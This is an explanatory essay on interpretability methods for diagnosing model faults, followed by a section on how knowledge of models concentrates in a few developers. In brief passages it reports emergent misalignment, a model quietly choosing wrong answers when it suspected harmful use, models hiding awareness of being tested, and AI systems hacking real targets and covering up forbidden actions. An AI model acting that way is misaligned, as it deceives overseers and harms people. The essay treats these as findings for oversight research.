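The main argument for recovering features from inside the network is that people often can't tell what caused an output from the output alone. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that two models can behave identically even though one reasons soundly and the other follows a brittle rule of thumb. In their example, a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". The English sentence doesn't give the doctor's sex, but Spanish grammar requires a choice. One model might use the masculine for anybody whose sex is unknown, while another might have learned that doctors are men. Both would produce this translation, but only the second has the bias that a developer would want to remove.

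A tester could tell the two models apart from their outputs by trying the same sentence with a nurse, but only if the tester thought of that test. Lee and colleagues hope that looking inside a model will help with three tasks: finding the cause of a known fault, detecting a bad mechanism behind an output that looks right, and predicting failures before anyone has seen them. For the last two, the developer has no wrong output to start from.

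### A sparse autoencoder, step by step

The sparse autoencoder is the best-known tool for separating features that overlap in superposition. It is a separate network that learns to express the original network's representations as sums of a few directions from a large set called the dictionary.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe the version that Anthropic used. It takes a representation x, a list of D activations, and first passes it through an encoder, which computes an activity for each of F features:

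fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of D weights and bᵢ is a bias. F is much larger than D, and the ReLU sets most activities to exactly zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild the representation from the features that remain:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and c is a fixed list of biases. Training adjusts all the weights, biases and directions to minimise the average of

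L = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ|dᵢ|

The first part is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt representation. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows in proportion to each feature's activity and is weighted by λ. The penalty includes the length |dᵢ| because without it, halving a feature's activity and doubling its direction vector would halve that feature's penalty without changing the reconstruction.

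A made-up example with two neurons and three features shows how the parts work together. Let the directions have length 1 and stand 120° apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

Suppose the encoder uses the same directions, each bias bᵢ is −0.05, c is zero and λ is 0.1. For the representation x = (0.9, 0.1), the encoder gives feature 1 an activity of 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85. The sums for features 2 and 3 are −0.41 and −0.59, so the ReLU sets both to zero. The decoder rebuilds x as (0.85, 0), which is close, but an exact reconstruction needs a second feature.

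| Description of x | Squared error | Sparsity penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 d₁ | 0.0125 | 0.0850 | 0.0975 |
| 0.958 d₁ + 0.115 d₂ | 0 | 0.107 | 0.107 |

Training leads to the description with one feature because its loss is lower, and the small remainder is left unexplained. The penalty also reduces the activity of feature 1 to 0.85, when 0.9 would fit better. Both effects follow from the design and also occur in large autoencoders.

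The features come out of training without labels, so researchers look up the inputs that activate each one most strongly and try to guess what those inputs have in common.

### From a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2023, Anthropic's researchers applied the method to a one-layer transformer. They decomposed its 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for Arabic script and DNA sequences. The model was tiny, and many people doubted the method would work on a commercial one.

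Templeton and colleagues tested this on Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling. They trained three autoencoders on activations from halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token (a word or piece of a word), which is fewer than one in 100,000 of the largest autoencoder's features. Many features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, and the researchers counted these as dead.

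| Features in the autoencoder | Share dead | Features left |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

One of the surviving features responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. Others responded to sarcasm, errors in code, and deception.

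To check an interpretation, the team needed two kinds of evidence. First, the concept should be present whenever the feature is active. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, scored this by rating samples of text from 0 (no connection with the proposed concept) to 3 (a clean match). Second, changing the feature's activity should change the output in a way that fits the concept. When the researchers held the bridge feature at ten times its usual maximum, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

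The second kind of evidence matters more for diagnosis, because a feature can accompany an error without causing it. Templeton and colleagues also caution against inferring much from the mere existence of a deception feature. A model needs to represent lies to summarise a crime novel, so the feature doesn't show that the model lies to its users.

### Tracing an answer through the features

A list of active features doesn't show how the model got from the question to the answer. Anthropic's researchers introduced attribution graphs in 2025 to trace those steps. According to Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, they first build a replacement model, in which a more readable component called a cross-layer transcoder stands in for the network's multilayer perceptrons (the blocks of neurons in each layer). Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder uses sparse features. But a sparse autoencoder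 only rewrites a representation, while a transcoder imitates the computation that turns a block's input into its output, and each of its features can contribute to several later layers.

For a single prompt, the researchers then hold the attention patterns fixed (these determine which earlier words the model draws on at each point). The influence of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

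influence of s on t = (activity of s) × (weight from s to t)

The influences on a feature add up, together with an error term for whatever the transcoder does not reproduce. The researchers discard the weak influences, group related features, and draw the rest as a graph that runs from the words of the prompt to the output.

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a published graph for this prompt showed that the model first determined that Dallas is in Texas and then combined "Texas" with "say a capital" to predict Austin, rather than relying on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

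In an example with invented numbers, "Texas" has an activity of 2 and a weight of 1.5 towards "Austin", so it contributes 3. "Say a capital" has an activity of 1 and a weight of 2, so it contributes 2. A direct path from "Dallas" and the error term add 0.5 each, which brings the total to 6. Half of that comes from "Texas", so the graph predicts that switching "Texas" off would halve the support for "Austin".

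Such predictions need testing on the original model, because the graph describes the replacement model. In the Dallas case, the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". In another test, they gave the model the prompt "the opposite of small is" and replaced the values for "antonym" with those for "synonym", and it answered "little" instead of "large". *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Dallas study on another company's model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a different method that used the model's plain neurons. It found small groups of neurons that mapped a city to its state, and altering them could change the answer. The intermediate step therefore seems to be real rather than an artifact of Anthropic's transcoder.

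Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that its graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come mainly from that quarter, and even for those, the graphs cover only part of what the model does. Developers have to explain whichever prompt went wrong, so they can't choose prompts that suit the method, as researchers demonstrating it can.

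### Features behind faults

OpenAI researchers used features to explain emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad examples in one narrow area starts to behave badly in many others. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how they trained models to give, for example, incorrect advice in a single field, and found that the models also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They passed activations from before and after this training through a sparse autoencoder and looked for the features whose activity had risen most. One of these, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, normally responded to the words of morally questionable characters.

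The researchers then tested whether the feature caused the misbehaviour. Turning it up made the original model misbehave, and turning it down made the misaligned models behave better. A natural reading is that training on bad advice strengthened a character the model had learned from its earlier training text, rather than teaching it a separate fault for each subject. That would explain why the misbehaviour spread so far. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely removed the misbehaviour.

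This is good causal evidence, but the researchers had created the fault themselves, and they knew which data had caused it and what kind of misbehaviour to look for. The feature explained why the fault spread, which the training data alone did not, but nobody needed it to discover that something was wrong.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a second case, a fault in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had already released. The model correctly answered all 129 questions in a set where each had two possible answers. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, roughly what guessing would produce. The model chose the wrong letters without giving any sign of refusing.

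The researchers traced this to how the model attended to the options. Features that detected harm interacted with a refusal feature, and together they reduced how much certain parts of the network attended to the correct answer. Turning down that single refusal feature raised the number of correct answers from about 62 to about 120, an accuracy of 93%. Anthropic asks readers to treat the result as preliminary. Before relying on this fix, a developer would still have to check whether it makes the model help with requests it should refuse.

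The cases from 2026 rely less on sparse autoencoders. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the method, which uses two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. In the audit, the descriptions helped diagnose safety-relevant behaviours and revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

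A written description is much easier to use than a numbered feature with a list of example texts. It also reads like a first-hand account, but the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being truthful or even understandable. A fluent description could contain the information needed for reconstruction and still get some detail wrong, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods.

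Access to a model's internals can also show that a repair has failed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models that had gone through "unlearning", training meant to remove hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped show how. A developer who looked only at test scores would have missed this, because the models did worse on questions about the subject, as intended.

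### What the dictionary leaves out

The features in these studies account for only part of a network's activity. Templeton and colleagues report that their autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Variance uses squared distances, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. At 35%, the missing part is typically about 59% as long as the activation's distance from the average (√0.35 ≈ 0.59).

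Some of the remainder may be unimportant noise, and some may belong to features that a larger dictionary would contain. Larger dictionaries do contain more features, and Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts generally required larger dictionaries to get their own features. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet could list every borough of London, but even the autoencoder with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them.

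This makes diagnosis harder, because the faults that survive ordinary testing tend to involve rare cases. Representing a rare concept does little to lower the average reconstruction error, so training puts little pressure on the autoencoder to give it a feature, just as training put little pressure on the original network to give it its own direction. If a concept is missing from an explanation of a failure, it may have played no role, or the dictionary may lack a feature for it. The researchers write that they have no rigorous way to tell whether their features faithfully capture the model's computations.

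### Separate runs, different features

An autoencoder can learn different features each time it is trained, even on the same data. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose changed only the random starting values between runs. With dictionaries of about 131,000 features for one part of Llama 3 8B, the runs shared only around 30% of their features, and the rest depended on the starting values.

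Defenders can reply that different features may still describe the same activations correctly, just as one map can divide a country into counties and another into river basins. A developer could also train several autoencoders and trust only the features that recur. But this would discard most of the features in each dictionary, and one of those might best describe the fault.

The data used to train the autoencoder matter too. Lee and colleagues mention a refusal feature that researchers had found in activations from chat conversations but that did not generalise to ordinary web text. A developer who used it might explain a chatbot's refusals correctly but misjudge the same model when it summarises web pages.

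### Several explanations of one network

Even if every training run returned the same dictionary, that dictionary might not match the features the network uses. Suppose a layer represents pictures that each show one object, either blue or red and either a triangle or a square. It uses four directions of length 1 at right angles to one another, for blue, red, triangle and square, so the representation of a blue triangle is

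x = blue + triangle

An autoencoder with four features could learn these four directions. It would describe the blue triangle with two features, each with an activity of 1, at a penalty of 2λ. But it could instead learn one direction for each combination: blue triangle, blue square, red triangle and red square. The blue triangle would need only one feature, with an activity of √2, at a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both sets of directions can reconstruct every picture, but training is more likely to produce the second because its penalty is lower. A later layer of the network may still use colour and shape separately. If that layer handles blue wrongly, a developer with the second set will find no feature for blue and may conclude that the model has two separate faults, one with blue triangles and one with blue squares.

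Even after a feature has been found, its interpretation can be ambiguous. Lee and colleagues return to the Spanish translation example and imagine training data in which all doctors are men and all men are doctors. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine could be detecting doctors or detecting men. Every example in the data fits both readings, but the model would be biased only if the neuron detects doctors. A sentence about a male teacher would distinguish the two, because it should activate the neuron only if the neuron detects men.

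Small networks let researchers check how common such ambiguity is. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues trained tiny networks on logical functions and listed every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same network's behaviour, a single circuit could be interpreted in several ways, and more than one algorithm passed the usual causal tests.

Lee and colleagues conclude that current explanations often fail to help repair models. Changing a feature may affect several behaviours, or work on one input and fail on a similar one, and several features may seem to cause the same behaviour. They want researchers to state explanations that a test could prove wrong, that others can reproduce, and that predict what the model will do on new inputs. More than one explanation can meet this standard. Two explanations that make the same predictions for every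 input the model will receive are equally useful for finding its errors, but a developer rarely knows all those inputs in advance.

### Google DeepMind's tests

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results that affected the field more than any of these theoretical objections. The team wanted to detect harmful intent in users' requests and compared features from sparse autoencoders with linear probes. A linear probe is a much simpler tool. Researchers collect examples with labels, here harmful and harmless requests, and fit a single direction w and a number b so that

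w · h + b

is positive for harmful requests and negative for the rest, where h is the model's representation of the request.

The probes worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of requests absent from their training examples. No single autoencoder feature could separate even the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the new kinds of requests. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes fitted to the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original representations also did worse, so the reconstructions must have lost information that mattered for the task. Arora and colleagues also note that methods trained with labels often outperform sparse dictionaries.

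A probe can detect only what someone has already thought to label. That is enough for monitoring a known danger, such as requests for help with a weapon. But the pneumonia researchers would not have labelled patients by whether the model wrongly treated asthma as protective, because they didn't know about the problem. Sparse autoencoders are most likely to help with unknown problems like this one, since they produce features without labels. DeepMind's tests measured detection of a known concept, so they are strong evidence against using autoencoders to detect known concepts, but weaker evidence about whether autoencoders can uncover unknown faults.

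### Are the neurons readable after all?

Sparse autoencoders have also lost some of their original justification. Researchers turned to them because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated features, but several studies from 2026 suggest that neurons are more readable than people thought.

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with autoencoder features on a grammatical task, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents are". Like Gao and colleagues, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task by itself, and they measured its faithfulness:

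faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A circuit's score is based on how strongly the model prefers the correct verb to the wrong one when only the circuit is working normally. This preference is compared with that of the full model and that of the model with every unit fixed at its average activation. A circuit that does the task as well as the whole model scores 1. About 200 neurons came close to that, which made neurons as compact a description as autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had underrated neurons partly because they used the output of each block, after the network has mixed the neurons' activations together. Measuring the activations before this step made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error, because they are parts of the model itself.

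Cammarata goes much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, and argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. In image networks, Cammarata attributes most of the confusion to flaws in an old design. In an improved version of that network, of the same size and trained on the same data, 99–100% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, counted separately) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

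According to the essay, the meanings a neuron detects often look like a mixture but are related. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". A researcher who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

Cammarata admits that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many of a neuron's weak activations are examined. Weak activations can matter for diagnosis, because many small contributions can add up to a wrong answer. The estimate for Qwen3-32B is also preliminary. It challenges the belief that large networks use superposition so heavily that their neurons are unreadable, but it does not refute the mathematics showing that networks can use superposition. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports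 that this work particularly interested OpenAI's chief executive during talks about buying or partnering with Goodfire.

Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful in practice. Neurons they selected without labelled examples detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels. This matches DeepMind's finding that labels help when people know what they want to detect. Comparing each neuron before and after further training also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in test models, some of which had emergent misalignment. The training had reused the neurons' existing functions, which fits OpenAI's account of a character the model knew beforehand.

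### The field in late 2026

The two best-known interpretability teams have moved away from trying to understand whole networks. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, begins his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with an example that influenced the change, Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested.

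A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic. The team had mainly aimed to break networks into interpretable components and describe how these work together. It now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research into how models think and generalise. Two of its priorities are monitoring models for unexpressed bad intentions and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

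Lindsey's reasons for the shift are mostly about growing demand. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its earlier models at solving problems without written reasoning. Claude and other systems have used hacking techniques against real people and computers, and have tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such incidents often need to know what the model was representing when it acted, which its outputs may not show.

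Researchers keep developing new tools for reading a model's intermediate layers. One is the Jacobian lens, which identifies the concepts an activation represents from its average effect on later parts of the model. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presents an improved version that discards text positions with noisy effects and more reliably reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. With tools like this, an investigator can find that a model was representing "Texas" without fully working out how it got there.

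*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), asks whether understanding how models work makes them safer. Researchers can now extract features from models with billions of parameters, but Barez and colleagues think it is unclear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests miss. They list unstable features as a known problem of sparse autoencoders, and warn more generally that a partial or incorrect explanation can create false confidence. They recommend using mechanistic and behavioural evidence together, and propose a common framework for judging explanations, which the field still lacks.

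## How knowledge of a model concentrates in a few developers

A developer repairing a model needs to know much that even a complete list of its learned features would leave out, such as why the team threw away a fifth of the training data, which repairs had already failed, and which alarms the team had learned to ignore. People carry this knowledge in their heads and take it with them when they leave. Those who worry about losing it want each model to have several people who can both change it and understand it, regardless of what researchers discover inside the network.

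### Naur's argument about programs

Writing about ordinary software, the computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is knowledge in the programmers' minds, which he called a theory. The program text, which most people see as the product, and its documentation were secondary. He took the term from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom people have a theory of an activity if they can carry it out, explain it, justify what they do and answer questions about it.

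Programmers who have the theory of a program can explain what each part of it corresponds to in the world and why each part is the way it is. They can also see how a requested change would fit into the existing program. Naur held that no documentation fully passes on these abilities.

In one of his two cases, a team wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. It worked very well, and a second team set out to extend it to a slightly larger language. The second team had the full annotated text, extensive written discussion of the design, and advice from the original programmers. Even so, several of its major proposals ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and relied on patches that would have destroyed the simplicity of the design. The original programmers spotted these mistakes instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other people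 later took over the compiler without the original programmers' advice. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but a mass of additions had made it ineffective.

In the other case, a company sold a system of about 200,000 lines of code for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time for several years, since it was being designed. They relied almost entirely on memory and the annotated program text, and couldn't think of any other documentation that would help them. Customers' programmers had the documentation and full guidance, yet they regularly ran into difficulties that the company's fault-finders resolved easily.

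Naur argued that fitting a change into a program depends on noticing that a new demand resembles something the program already does. He thought nobody could reduce such resemblances to rules, any more than they could the likeness between two faces. Know-how that people use but have not written down is usually called tacit knowledge. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Mary Shaw (2026) gives the example of a chemical plant that had installed a central control room. The room gave the company less control than it expected, because experienced operators had been anticipating trouble from smells and changes in sound as they walked through the plant.

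Naur called a program dead once the team that held its theory had broken up. A dead program may still run and produce useful results, so the loss may go unnoticed until someone asks for a change that nobody knows how to make sensibly. Naur considered it "strictly impossible" to rebuild a theory from documentation alone, and thought a new team would usually do better to write the program again. While a program is alive, newcomers can acquire its theory only by working closely with people who already have it.

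Two cases from experience can't prove that something is impossible. A new team whose theory of the program differs from the old team's may still understand the program well enough to repair a particular fault. But the compiler case is good evidence that thorough documentation can be inadequate even for motivated and competent readers.

### The truck factor

The truck factor, the number of people whose departure would stop a project, is an attempt to measure how widely a team shares a theory. Naur offered no such measure. The worry about depending on a few people dates back to at least 1994, when an employee of a US government institute told the Python mailing list that people at a meeting had objected to using the young programming language because it depended on its creator, Guido van Rossum.

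In 2016, Avelino, Passos and colleagues, in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, proposed a way to calculate the number from a project's version history, the record of who changed which file. For each file, every developer gets a Degree-of-Authorship score:

DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 for the person who created the file and 0 for everyone else. DL is the number of changes the developer has made to the file, and AC is the number that other people have made. Because of the logarithm, each additional change by other people lowers the developer's score by less. The four constants come from earlier experiments on other software.

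A developer counts as an author of a file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score for that file. The method then removes developers one at a time, starting with the one who has authored the most files, until the remaining authors cover less than half of the project. The truck factor is the number of developers removed.

A hypothetical repository for training a model has five scripts that clean the data, define the network, train it, evaluate it and deploy it. Ana created the training script and has changed it ten times, while Ben has changed it five times.

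| Developer | FA | DL | AC | Calculation | DOA | Share of highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 10 | 5 | 3.293 + 1.098 + 1.640 − 0.575 | 5.46 | 100% |
| Ben | 0 | 5 | 10 | 3.293 + 0 + 0.820 − 0.770 | 3.34 | 61% |

Only Ana counts as an author of this script. Suppose that, by the same calculation, Ana is also the sole author of the data-cleaning and network-definition scripts, Ben is the sole author of the service script, and both are authors of the evaluation script. Without Ana, only two of the five files (40%) still have an author, so the repository has a truck factor of one.

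Small changes can alter the result. If Ben had changed the training script nine times instead of five, the scores would be about 4.00 for Ben and 5.29 for Ana. Ben would then have 76% of the highest score and count as an author. Without Ana, he would cover 60% of the files, so the truck factor would be two. This would be true even if the four extra changes only corrected spelling in the comments.

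Avelino and colleagues applied the method to 133 popular projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The truck factor was one for 34% of them and two for another 31%, so about two thirds depended on one or two people. The core of the Linux operating system had the highest, 57. The result depends heavily on which files are counted. Homebrew, a program that installs other software, had a truck factor of 250 when the count included the thousands of installation recipes that outsiders had contributed, and 2 when it left them out.

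The researchers then asked the developers whether their projects would be in trouble without the people the method had identified. Among the projects that gave a clear answer, 30 agreed at least in part and 27 disagreed, mostly because they thought others could take over. Some projects had already lost such people. PocketHub, an app for using GitHub on phones, was almost inactive. Homebrew-Cask had carried on without trouble, and a developer credited its documentation and colleagues who were ready to teach newcomers the rules. A low truck factor is therefore a reason to look more closely at a project, but it is a poor predictor of whether the project will collapse.

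*Bus factor of top GitHub projects* (Rimek, 2022), a post on the blog of the software company Metabase, covered about 95% of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub. Almost half had a bus factor of two or less, and only 10% had six or more. Among the types of software compared, machine learning had the most projects with a bus factor of ten or higher. The post gives this as a number of projects, so the proportion of machine learning projects at that level could be less impressive. It also assigns each file to whoever edited the most lines in it, a different rule from that of Avelino and colleagues, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

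### Nobody wrote the weights

Both counts concern code. The tool Rimek used works out ownership only for text files, so it ignores the binary files in which developers usually store a trained model's weights. A machine learning project could therefore have a truck factor of twelve even if none of those developers understands the model it distributes.

In Naur's view, someone who has the theory of a program can explain why each part is the way it is. No one can explain a model's weights in this way. The only explanation for a weight of 0.37 in the digit classifier is that training moved it there because the error fell, and the same is true of the other 13,001 numbers. The developers also can't say what most of the weights correspond to in the world. To change the model's behavior, they often have to retrain it and see what happens.

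A model's developers know where the training data came from, what they filtered out and why, which settings made earlier runs fail, and what each part of the error function was for. This knowledge can be enough to find a fault. OpenAI's staff were able to trace the goblins in their models' output to a score meant to encourage a particular style because people at the company knew that the score existed and what it rewarded. General education can remedy the lack of skill that Burrell lists among the sources of opacity, but it doesn't replace the developers' knowledge, because no course covers the history of one company's model.

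Naur's advice to discard a dead program and start again is also harder to follow for a model. A new team could train a replacement, but might need the old team's data and a lot of computing power. The replacement would also learn its own features, so the new team would have to find its faults from scratch.

### What engineers know about their models

In *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 engineers responsible for deployed models in applications including chatbots, autonomous vehicles and finance. Many had not built the models they looked after. One said some of the models had been around for six or seven years.

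Most of the bugs the engineers described were one-offs. One engineer had forgotten to remove apostrophes and other special characters from text. Another found that the value the system substituted for missing data had become corrupted. On a third team, half the values in one input had been missing "for a long time". A change to another team's training code swapped two variables, yet training accuracy was high. A reviewer happened to notice the mistake, and the engineer who described it knew of no other way anyone would have found it. When nearly every fault is new, a list of past faults is less useful than a colleague who has investigated many of them and knows where to look.

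Engineers also set up automatic checks on the data, such as an alarm that goes off when an input falls outside a certain range. Several said these checks become hard to maintain when people leave, because their successors have trouble interpreting them. A maximum of 120 for a patient's heart rate, for instance, might come from medical knowledge, from a faulty sensor that somebody replaced years ago, or from a guess. Some teams bought monitoring services instead, but complained that they could not interpret the statistics or act on them.

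Knowing which alarms to ignore is a skill. If a system has 100 independent checks and each gives a false alarm on 1% of days, there will be at least one false alarm on 63% of days (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). One engineer estimated that 90% of alarms needed no immediate action. At another company, newcomers were so overwhelmed in their first two turns on call that they now shadow an experienced colleague until they recognise the patterns. This method is consistent with Naur's account of how programmers learn a system, but it takes up two people's time and works only while the experienced colleague is still there.

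Quick repairs add to what a successor has to know. When one model kept failing to recognise the name of Egypt's president, which has many spellings, the engineer added a rule that looked for similar strings of letters. This took far less work than relabelling the data and retraining. Another team's chatbot sometimes made up opening hours, so the team blocked any suggested reply that contained a time. Such filters accumulate, and one engineer said that removing them was too risky even after the model had improved, because something else might fail. The system's behaviour then depends on both the model's weights and the added rules, and the people who know why the rules were added may have left.

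*Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an earlier account of the same interviews, describes in more detail what happens after such departures. One engineer spoke of parts of a system that nobody touched because it was already running and the main developer had left the company. Another looked after models so old and poorly documented that the engineer had little idea what they should do, which makes it difficult even to notice a fault.

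Interviews like these can show that the problems occur, but not how common they are or how many failures they cause. Shankar and colleagues spoke only to engineers and did not compare teams that had lost people with teams that had not.

A study in a different industry found some of the same problems. In *Exploring Collaboration and Communication Challenges in ML Engineering Teams*, Azamnouri, Haug and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at one large semiconductor company, where models help detect defects in products. Four of them complained about documentation. It often left out the reasons for decisions, such as why a team had cleaned data in a certain way or chosen a type of network. A large shared database used numerical codes for types of measurement, with no clear record of what each code meant. Two people said colleagues ignored the documentation that did exist.

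The company's shortage of specialists made the concentration worse. Data scientists often handled everything from extracting the data to building the model, and one person had enough work for several. Another person there noted that individual colleagues were highly skilled but that nobody kept an overall view of how the components fitted together. In one project, a team expected to spend 100 hours integrating a component, but the job took about two after a direct conversation cleared up what each side needed. These are the recollections of a few people at one company, but the example fits Naur's point that people who hold a theory can quickly settle what others struggle to work out from documents.

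### Code that its author did not write

The truck factor assumes that people understand the code they have written. *The Substrate Collapse* (Wheeler, 2026) argues that AI has broken this link. In the past, a person usually had to write code before it could enter a project, and writing it forced them to form at least a temporary theory of what it should do. Now an AI agent can generate a whole module, and a person can accept it after careful study, after a glance, or without reading it. The version history may look the same in each case. If an agent had written all ten of Ana's changes to the training script, Ana's score would still be 5.46.

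Wheeler concludes that the truck factor and related measures are useless for AI-written code, and that no adjustment could repair them, because any record of authorship is now compatible with full understanding or with none. This does not follow, because a record can be compatible with every level of understanding and still make some levels more likely than others. People who spend two hours reviewing a change probably understand it better, on average, than people who accept it in ten seconds. A measure that included review time might therefore recover part of the link between authorship and understanding, though data would be needed to show how much.

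There is little data so far on the link between writing code and understanding it. Wheeler's paper makes an argument without new measurements, and Wheeler acknowledges that none of its three main pieces of evidence measures this link directly. In a trial of early-2025 tools by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, experienced developers were about 19% slower with AI but believed they were about 20% faster. This suggests that people misjudge how AI affects their work, but it concerns speed, and METR thinks the tools of early 2026 probably do make developers faster. Liu and colleagues studied AI-written code rather than what its owners know about it, and found that AI-written changes removed more superficial flaws than they added but introduced more security problems than they fixed.

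Two other findings that Wheeler mentions are more relevant. The software company Faros AI reported a sharp rise in the share of changes that teams accept without any review, and people can hardly understand code that nobody has read. Wheeler also cites a controlled experiment by Sankaranarayanan in which AI assistance reduced novice programmers' comprehension while the usual measures of output still looked good. An intervention protected the novices' understanding, so the loss was avoidable. But novices working on small tasks may differ a good deal from a professional team maintaining a large system.

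Wheeler proposes a test using systems that consist largely of AI-written code. Some of these systems will have a high truck factor but a team that scores poorly on a direct measure of understanding. Wheeler predicts that these teams will take longer to resolve new kinds of incidents and that their first repairs will fail more often. The argument would be wrong if the truck factor still predicted these outcomes as well as it did before. Nobody can run the test yet, because there is no way to measure a whole team's understanding of a whole system. If Wheeler is right, a machine learning team may come to know as little about its training code as it does about its model's weights.

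### Documentation and its limits

When Avelino and colleagues asked developers what could help a project cope with losing its main authors, 36 answers mentioned documentation, more than twice as many as mentioned an active community, the next most common reply. For trained models, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, which are short documents that describe what a model is for and how well it performs, including on different groups of people.

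If developers never tested a model on children, they can use a model card to warn a new owner not to use it on them. But cards describe finished models, and Shankar and colleagues see a greater need for records of experiments, especially failed ones. Without such records, a successor may spend weeks on a repair that the previous team already knew wouldn't work. Engineers don't keep them because writing slows them down. One told the researchers that the team learns faster than it can document, and that colleagues don't want to read many versions of the same document.

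A training logbook, which a team fills in as it works, can preserve some of what its developers know. Meta published one in 2022 for its language model OPT-175B, with the researchers' notes on crashes, restarts and changed settings. Unlike a report written afterwards, a logbook has dated entries that show which explanations came before the results. This matters because some of the engineers in *Operationalizing Machine Learning* admitted that people try many things and then invent a plausible explanation for whatever worked. An explanation recorded beforehand may still be wrong, and a reader who was not there may not see why an entry mattered.

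Shaw describes documentation as hard to create and quick to become obsolete, although it is often the only record of why designers made their choices. Shaw also reports that in several papers at a 2026 conference on software architecture, AI tools that read the code largely succeeded in recovering how a system's parts depended on one another, but mostly failed to recover the ideas behind that structure. A tool with access to a team's messages and meeting notes could do better if someone had stated the reasons at the time.

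In 2011, two US banking regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance asking banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", in which informed people who had not built a model would look for its limitations and have enough standing to get it changed. The guidance also called for documentation that would let someone unfamiliar with the model understand how it worked and what it assumed.

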